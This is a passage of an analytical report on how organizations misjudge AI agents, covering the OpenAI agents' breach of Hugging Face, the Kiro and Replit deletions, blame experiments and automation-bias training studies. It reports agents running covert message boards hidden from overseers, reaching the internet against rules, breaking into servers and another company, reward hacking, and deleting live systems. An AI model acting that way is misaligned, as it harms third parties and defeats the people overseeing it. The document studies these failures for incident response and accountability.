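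If participants had wrongly expected failures to be visible, correcting that expectation should have produced this kind of improvement. Practice could also have produced it, and the study can't rule that out because no group continued without feedback. One participant also said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which is a belief about the experiment rather than about agents.

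If people do expect to be alerted when an agent fails, they may have learned this from something other than scripts. Programmers rely on tests to catch errors in code that they or their colleagues wrote, and a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to report when it gets stuck. Convincing that manager that the agent is not a script would not change this expectation.

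## How OpenAI read the early warnings before the Hugging Face breach

People who receive an alert about an agent may investigate it, find the cause and still let the agent continue, as OpenAI staff did in June 2026. Two weeks later, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives dates for most of what staff saw and did, but explains very little of their reasoning.

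The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. In one, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products and relied on isolated environments to contain the agents. The agents could still fetch software from an internal package server. On May 12, during a training run, an agent used that server to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like it and left their own on the server.

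### What staff saw and did

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no action |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
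| July 5–7 | After the server failed, responders found an unauthorized account and signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
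| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

The breach, on July 11–13, is missing from the table because nobody at OpenAI noticed it. Four days after it ended, the company was still asking whether it might be one of the victims. The July 19 alert showed no link to Hugging Face either. Responders made the connection after Hugging Face told them it had already replaced two of the credentials they had found, and that the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in its own investigation.

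The report covers the June 27 decision in one sentence and leaves it out of the table of key events. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that OpenAI published the same day, does not mention it. But the decision is the most informative one in the case, because the responders already knew that agents had caused the alert and so were not mistaking them for a script or waiting for an error message that never came.

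The responders may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. If so, they mistook the agents' behavior for a normal part of the test, and the mistake had nothing to do with calling the agents "automation". This is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't say what the responders considered.

### What OpenAI admits

OpenAI concedes that on July 5 and 6, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That description fits leaders who had never heard of the board and so lacked information, whatever they believed about agents. It also fits a different failure, in which leaders knew about the board but thought it unimportant because they misjudged what agents might do with it.

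The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders lacked information. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so some staff knew about it more than a week before the leaders handled the July incident. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

OpenAI also writes that agents can behave in new ways that do not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". It gives this as a reason for changing its procedures and does not apply it to any particular decision. But such categories could have affected how staff read the warnings, even though everyone knew they were dealing with agents. Security staff look for intruders and software flaws, while alignment researchers look for models that cheat or deceive. Agents leaving notes for one another on a package server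 could concern both groups, and each might assume the other was responsible.

The July 5 response looks like the standard treatment of a compromised server. Responders closed the hole, replaced the credentials, rebuilt the machine and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Those steps would have stopped a script written to exploit that flaw. But the agents still had the same kind of task, and some came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the internet access were available. They were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and by the end of July 8 they had a new message board.

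Before the August report came out, thezvi complained in *What Happened* that OpenAI had patched the server but kept training the same models. The report contradicts the post's assumption that OpenAI learned of the board only when the server crashed. The complaint is still fair, because OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25.

The repair is the best evidence in this case that staff mistook the agents for simple automation. They knew that agents had broken in, but they rebuilt the server and did not address the agents' behavior. They may still have understood the agents well and believed that the rebuilt server would keep them out.

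### Information that did not travel

Much of the failure can be explained by the involvement of different people at each stage, regardless of how they thought about agents. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and different people led the response in July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, takes this view. A company could lose track of a warning about a faulty disk in the same way.

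A later disclosure suggests the information was even more scattered. OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). According to a timeline on Simon Willison's blog, the agents began posting on May 24. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16.

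The edits stopped on June 22, and Willison presumes OpenAI had shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company saw agents using an unauthorized message board and thought it serious enough to stop them, five days before on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. But the agents may have stopped because their runs ended, and another short burst of edits followed on July 1 and 2.

The people who knew about the board failed to alert the leaders. They may have tried and got no answer, or they may have seen nothing worth reporting. If they saw nothing worth reporting, their idea of what counts as an incident was part of the cause, so poor communication doesn't fully explain the failure. The two causes are hard to separate because the categories a company uses help decide which facts reach its leaders.

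### Pressure to finish the tests

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a further passage in which the employees say no extra security measures followed.

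OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

These emails count against the idea that everyone at the company misunderstood agents. At least two people saw the danger and described it to those in charge, who cited the schedule as a reason for going ahead. The restart on July 7, two days after responders found the break-in, is also consistent with haste.

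The link to the later decisions is weaker, because the emails concerned monitoring in general and no published evidence shows that the on-call staff of June 27 were thinking about a release date. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking, although it was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes staff who raised concerns and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, but they were worried about outsiders such as foreign governments getting hold of OpenAI's secrets.

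### A familiar kind of cheating

AI developers are used to models cheating on tests by finding unintended ways to earn a good score, which they call reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. It also says most cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A developer who sees this every week might view an agent that goes online to look for a missing file as one more case to patch.

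In that case, staff would have classified the behavior correctly but underestimated how far it could go. They could have known that an agent chooses its own steps and expected it to cheat, yet not expected it to break into another company. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, such staff would have set the loss, *L*, too low.

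This explanation fits June 27 better than July 5. By July 5, responders had evidence that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server, which goes well beyond looking up answers. Because they were familiar with cheating, they could still have believed that closing one security hole was enough, but OpenAI does not report that anyone reasoned this way.

### How much is hindsight

The warnings look obvious in a table that omits everything else the responders were seeing at the time. OpenAI does not disclose how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring, or how many proved harmless. If scans of the internal network were common during hacking tests and had always been harmless, letting another run continue may have been reasonable, even though it turned out badly.

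OpenAI's technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its shorter account says they "should have".

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. For its investigation, OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the present system includes those improvements, a test on the same incident probably overstates how well it works.

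The warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, which excuses OpenAI's decisions in May and June more than its decision to restart the tests in July. After July 5, OpenAI knew that its containment had failed. Even without knowing what would happen later at Hugging Face, it could have kept the tests off until someone had worked out what the agents were doing.

The published evidence suggests that scattered information best explains how OpenAI read the early warnings, because OpenAI reports that its leaders did not know what other staff had seen. Underestimating the models' abilities comes second, since Brockman admits to it. Treating the agents' behavior as a server problem probably made the July repair worse, but this is inferred from what responders did, because nobody has published what they thought.

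METR (2026), an outside review conducted with Redwood Research, focused on July 7–13 and left out the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI set those dates. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena, so internal messages from June and July may still come out.

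### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's planned changes address both the scattered information and the missing categories. The company is writing a list of severity triggers that will specify what behavior staff must report, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents, and what response each level requires. It will also name the teams that must take part in a response and decide who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The August report doesn't identify who approved the July 7 restart.

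The most serious alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, the new rule should help regardless of what the people on duty believe about agents.

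Such a rule might have helped on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented that if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious and paged someone immediately.

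The rule might have made no difference on June 27, because the responders knew the alert was accurate. A deadline for ruling out false alarms doesn't cover a real alarm that responders consider harmless. The severity triggers would have to cover that case, and the June 27 run would apparently have met at least one, because its agents were coordinating through an unauthorized message board.

Even if these rules work, their success won't show how much a mistaken view of agents contributed to the breach. After July, OpenAI changed its view of what its agents could do, but it also paused some training, moved staff to safety work and gave itself more time. Any of these changes could improve how it handles the next warning.

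OpenAI was still developing the triggers in August and does not appear to have published a finished version by early December. On November 2, it announced a security exercise in which outside researchers attack its defenses and test the repairs, but the announcement does not cover how staff decide whether to stop a run.

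## Who gets blamed when an agent causes harm

After an agent causes harm, someone has to decide what caused it and who is responsible, which is called attribution. An investigator used to investigating scripts will look for a coder or operator at fault, and may blame a person for something the agent chose to do. Investigators can also wrongly blame the agent for a risk that managers accepted.

### Blame follows whoever chose the means

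*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people in Britain and the United States judge such cases. Participants read a short story in which a user deals with an AI system, the system hacks into bank accounts, and money is lost. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

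The story had three versions, each read by more than 50 people. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only asks for money and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI also sets the goal, because it has concluded that money would bring it influence.

| Who chose what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
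| User chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Blame moved to the AI once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference.

In the first version, the AI works like a script, carrying out a method that a person picked. An investigator who wrongly sees an agent this way would probably blame the person too much. This is an inference from the results, because the participants in each version read about different events, and nobody tested two groups who understood the same event differently.

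People also judged humans more harshly than AI for the same conduct. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders got a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI following a human's orders. A human who chose to hack got 94, while an AI that made the same choice got 74. One explanation they offer is that people think a human is freer to refuse.

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI to the story. The company had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or skipped such tests altogether, and participants judged it about equally harshly in both cases. When the story included the company, participants judged the user less harshly, mainly when the AI had chosen the means, but judged the AI about the same. They were more lenient toward the user even though this version also said the user had left the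 AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, had a similar effect. In the case where the AI chose the means, the user's blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different. The number of parties listed in an incident report may therefore affect how much people blame the person who gave the instruction.

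The participants were paid volunteers who judged an invented crime and were given every fact, whereas a company's investigator has incomplete logs, knows the people involved, and may have a product or a reputation to protect.

### Amazon's account of the Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 is an example of such a dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

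Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It added that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

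The two accounts differ mainly over which facts to call the cause. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported on the permissions. According to its sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

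Amazon blamed a person and a setting, as one would expect if it saw the agent as a script. But Amazon also sells Kiro, and blaming user error is better for sales than saying that its agent deleted a live system. A press statement isn't enough to establish whether the company believed its own explanation.

Afterward, AWS trained staff and required peer review for access to live production systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The Decoder finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with a simple user error. But companies also add safeguards after human mistakes, so the timing doesn't show what Amazon thought had gone wrong.

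A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's online store. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times story about a briefing note for an engineering meeting. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and identified new uses of AI that still lacked established safeguards as a contributing factor. Fortune (2026) relays a CNBC report that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting.

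Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that a user error caused it and the company's systems let the error spread too far. It also told Fortune (2026) that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that junior engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake. But if AI did contribute, the deletion gave the engineers at the meeting one less reason to ask how.

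### Would a script have done this?

A substitution test can help settle such disputes. The investigator imagines a script doing the same job with the same access. If the script would have done the same damage, the agent's freedom to choose its steps does not explain the harm. If the script would not have, the agent's choice was one of the causes. The investigator then imagines the agent without the access it didn't need for the job, to see whether that access was also a cause.

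Amazon's statement addresses what could have happened through that role. A hurried engineer, or a script containing a delete command, could have destroyed the environment, but the test is what a script written for this job would have done. If the job was a small repair, the script would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step into it. That person would then have made the decision to delete, whereas in the Financial Times account, Kiro made it.

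| | Role that allows deletion | Role that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Script written for the repair | Makes the repair or stops with an error | Makes the repair or stops with an error |
| Kiro | Deletes the environment | Tries to delete it and gets refused |

The outage occurs in only one of the four cases. It required both the broad role and Kiro's choice, so each is what lawyers call a "but-for" cause. Amazon was right that access was a cause, but wrong to conclude that AI was not.

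Each cause needs a different remedy. A narrower role or a second approver would protect this environment from both Kiro and careless engineers. But neither would make an agent less inclined to solve problems by deleting things, and that inclination could do damage wherever an agent needs permission to delete. To address it, a company might change the agent's instructions, test how it behaves when a repair is difficult, or use another model. A company that records only "misconfigured role" as the cause has no reason to try any of these.

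The test's result depends on which script the investigator imagines. Some deployment scripts rebuild an environment on every run, and one of those would also have caused an outage. The fair comparison is with the script somebody would actually have written for the task. The test can also show that an agent was not at fault. For example, one agent approved a $45,000 invoice because its written procedure was out of date, and the first fix in that case is to update the procedure.

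Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned the second half of this test into an experiment. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, in 108 versions. Each version had the hazard that the original report blamed, and nearly all also had a matched control without it. They then ran agents in both. For each model, the effect of the hazard is:

chance of harm with the hazard − chance of harm without it

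In one incident, in July 2025, the coding company Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database. The report blamed a setup in which the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the reconstruction, running the software's tests wiped the live records, while in the control the tests used a temporary database. Agents destroyed the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

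The shared database was therefore a cause. But about half the sessions with the same database and access ended without harm, so the outcome also depended on what the agent did. Across all the reconstructions, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

The study also tested whether warnings would change the agent's choices. In selected reconstructions, the researchers left the hazard in place but added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. The rate of harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed at 83% to 98%. So people can reduce the damage by changing either the agent's surroundings or what the agent knows about them.

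A reconstruction shows that the reported cause can produce the harm in the models the researchers tested, but they can't tell what happened inside the company without its logs. Journalists can also blame an agent that did nothing wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### The nearest person

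In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who are blamed despite having had little control over a machine. The phrase compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. "Operator error" describes what they did, but leaves out the misleading light that led them to do it.

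The engineer in the Kiro case may have been in a similar position. If someone else set up the role and the engineer did not know how much it allowed, calling the incident "user error" blames the engineer for another person's configuration and the agent's decision. But there is evidence that the engineers had more control. An AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon did not name anyone or report any punishment.

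The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm can come from blaming people for a computer system's errors. From 1999, the Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches cover these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the cases, and public prosecutors brought others.

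In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls.

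The law of evidence made it harder for accused subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Subpostmasters could seldom produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it.

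Horizon was scripted automation, so this was not a case of mistaking an agent for a script. The Post Office still expected too much of it, assuming that any serious fault would be visible and that a discrepancy without a visible fault must be theft. Trust in the computer is only part of the explanation, because the inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organization kept maintaining that the system's data was accurate.

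An invoice agent that works under a clerk's login could put the clerk in the same position. If the agent amends an order to make the totals agree, an auditor who trusts the log will conclude that the clerk altered records to push through an overpayment. Giving the agent its own identity would prevent that mistake, but the auditor would still have to find out who allowed it to amend orders.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

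Blaming the agent can protect people who deserve some of the blame. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It argues that an agent produces output without any intent or knowledge of its own, and that the output results from human decisions, such as which goals OpenAI gave the agents and its decision to restart the tests in July.

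A report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy counts 64 days of operational failures, from the first warning to the discovery that a model was still running after OpenAI had supposedly stopped everything. The report calls such failures "AI model hazards" and defines them as conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held to account. It finds no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

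The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are looking into the breach, and Nguyen and colleagues are concerned partly about how these investigators spend their time. They warn that starting with why the models behaved as they did "risks building the company's defense for it", because OpenAI can then present the breach as a new scientific puzzle that nobody could have foreseen. Investigators would be dealing with more familiar legal questions if they first asked who approved the restart and what that person knew.

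Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objects to the word "rogue" because it is a humanlike description that hides important issues. Other accounts focus on the models. OpenAI wrote that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, stressed that no human had directed the intrusion and that the models had acted against their operators' intent. It also called for government action, so it was not excusing OpenAI.

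Carro and Lagnado's experiments partly support the critics. Participants blamed the user less when the AI had chosen the means, much as some managers accepted less accountability when supervising an "AI employee". But participants who blamed the AI heavily still assigned the developer a large causal role. They knew what the developer had done wrong because it was in the story. The public seldom knows this about a real company, so the questions investigators ask matter a great deal.

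The main reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that nobody can prevent a repeat without studying what the agent did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose looking for three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, such as its standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, for example a tool with more access than the task needs.
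- Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's handling of the task, as when it overlooks a fact or misunderstands a request.

Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but in this scheme they arise from the other two, so studying them leads back to decisions that people made. Investigators need logs of the agent's actions, its written reasoning, and information about its tools, most of which never becomes public. For Kiro, such records might show whether the agent knew that customers were using the environment. Labeling live systems clearly could help if it didn't know, but would be of little use if it knew and deleted the environment anyway. Amazon's public statement doesn't explain why Kiro chose deletion.

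Studying the agent can also strengthen a case against its developer. Whether OpenAI was careless to restart the tests depends on what it could have expected the agents to do next, and the best evidence of that is how they had behaved since May. Nguyen and colleagues are persuasive about responsibility, since OpenAI's managers remain responsible for the decision to restart, whatever is found about the model's behavior. Their claim that outputs are "simply" the result of human decisions is weaker as an account of causes, because although people decided to run the agents, nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

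### What California no longer lets defendants argue

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 316, in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes. The law covers only civil cases and doesn't make a company liable for everything its AI does. Defendants keep their other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can also show that someone else was partly at fault, according to the policy database AGORA. People are still responsible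 for injuries they cause through a lack of reasonable care, under the ordinary rule of negligence that the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill.

Suppose the invoice agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's bills for months and the supplier goes out of business. If the supplier sues in California, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the supplier contributed to the harm by mistyping order numbers, or that nobody could have foreseen the rejections.

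Courts may find it hard to separate the last argument, that the company could not have foreseen what the agent did, from the forbidden one, that the agent did it autonomously. The section defines artificial intelligence but not "autonomously". A company that treated its agent as a script might truthfully say that it did not foresee what the agent did. It would then be more useful to ask whether a reasonably careful company would have foreseen it, and published evidence of agents acting in unexpected ways makes ignorance harder to defend.

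The law stops a defendant from blaming the machine, but it does not address moral crumple zones, so a software vendor can still blame the customer's clerk who approved the payment. The ban would not have covered Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, because Amazon blamed a user.

### How incident databases record the cause

Researchers who collect AI incidents have to decide how to classify cases like Kiro's. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and uses Kiro as an example of "overextension of delegated authority". In the paper's account, which follows press reports, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and the engineer's place in the approval process, so a rule that required two people did not stop a change that neither had decided on. The category covers both the access and the agent's use of it. The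 public database the paper drew on lists the case under the headline "Amazon AI coding bot causes AWS China outage", which mentions only the agent.

Some schemes for classifying incidents make it easier than others to record two causes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let one incident count under several kinds of failure. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, separates "AI failures" from "failures of human oversight" but notes that both can occur at once. Wang, Alam and colleagues gave each incident in their reconstructions a single root cause. When a report listed several, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so an unclear instruction that led an agent to delete the wrong database would count as "wrong target". That rule suits a study of agents' decisions, but a manager who read only the label would not learn that the instruction was unclear.

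*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records the AI's role separately. The agent itself acted in 380 of the 487 records, was the target of an attack in 69, and produced output that a person acted on in 36. The other two involved only drawing out a response. The registry also flags 113 records, nearly a quarter, in which the AI's role is open to dispute.

The two largest public databases leave out much of the information needed for a substitution test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that neither records how much freedom the agent had, how many steps it took after the last human input, or whether anyone had to approve the harmful step. Without those facts, a reader can't tell whether the agent chose that step or was ordered to take it.

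Databases of harm also omit cases in which an agent took the same risk and nothing went wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off approval prompts on machines that held credentials for live databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company found the deletions authorized and harmless and did not treat them as security incidents. The agents kept access that would let them delete important data, and because no harm had occurred, nobody had to determine who was at fault for that access.

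## Training that corrected users' picture of a machine

Recalibration means bringing a person's or an organization's picture of a system closer to how the system behaves, and an organization can try it with its staff before anything goes wrong. Researchers have tried to recalibrate drivers, pilots and students at simulated controls, or at least to make them check more, by describing the machine's limits, letting them see it fail, making them answerable for results and changing the task. Nearly all of these experiments used systems much simpler than AI agents, and several are more than 25 years old.

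### Telling drivers about limits

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested whether reading a description of the system beforehand still affected people once they had used it. Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, covers the same experiment and a follow-up on real roads.

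Each of 51 people read one of three descriptions of the same system. One was correct, one left out the problems that drivers would meet, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometers of simulated highway with the system three times within six weeks, while working on a visual task. Drivers who expect trouble should put such a task aside, so the researchers used the pace of this work to measure how alert people were to the system's limits.

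| Description | Alertness to the system's limits | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Present before drivers met a problem | Rose steadily |
| Left out real problems | Appeared only after drivers had met a problem | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Added problems that never occurred | Declined by the second drive | Started lower, then rose |

With use, all three groups' mental models moved toward that of the correctly informed group. Experience therefore corrected even a bad description, but drivers who had read the idealized version had to encounter each problem before they watched for it. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator but poor for someone overseeing an invoice agent, who would find out that it can pay the wrong supplier only after it had done so.

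In the simulator, warnings about failures that drivers never encountered faded from their mental models. This was sensible, because those warnings were false. The road study suggests that true warnings fade too. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read about it in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Limits described in the manual tended to drop out of their mental models if they did not encounter them. The drivers learned most on the first drive, and their learning leveled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

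Suppose a company warns a clerk that the invoice agent may amend an order to make the totals agree, and this happens on one invoice in a thousand. The clerk has about a 61% chance of reviewing 500 invoices without meeting a case, and may have forgotten the warning by then. Such long gaps are more likely when failures are rarer, so a single briefing at launch probably gives the least protection against rare and expensive mistakes.

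The dissertation recommends reminding users of a system's limits from time to time, for example on the car's display. This is a recommendation, not a result, and an older experiment suggests that some reminders have no effect.

### Warning people about their own mistakes

Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews also compared three kinds of training. All 144 students heard the usual warning that the aid could fail. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. They told the rest that they must check, and also explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

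| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check the aid, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. Ordering people to check did not, and neither did the word "Verify", perhaps because it appeared every time and so did not indicate which instructions to doubt. No version reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not announce them. A wrong instruction gives a person something to check, but when the aid misses an event, the person has to remember to look without any cue.

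The explanation cut the errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction, but students who heard it still followed 43% of the machine's wrong instructions. They also started flying soon after the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted a week. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the explanation reduced one type of error but eliminated neither type.

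The students in all three groups had heard the same description of the aid, but the successful briefing also accurately described how people behave around such aids. A company might therefore get its clerks to check payments better, without changing their idea of what an agent is, by telling them that people in their position tend to approve a recommended payment without opening the warehouse receipt.

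### Letting people see the machine fail

Showing people a failure may work better than describing one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for ignoring the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that regulated the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings.

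Training took more than four hours over two days, and the first day covered finding and managing faults by hand. On the second day, the experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback after each practice unit to make sure the students had noticed.

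Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
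| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |
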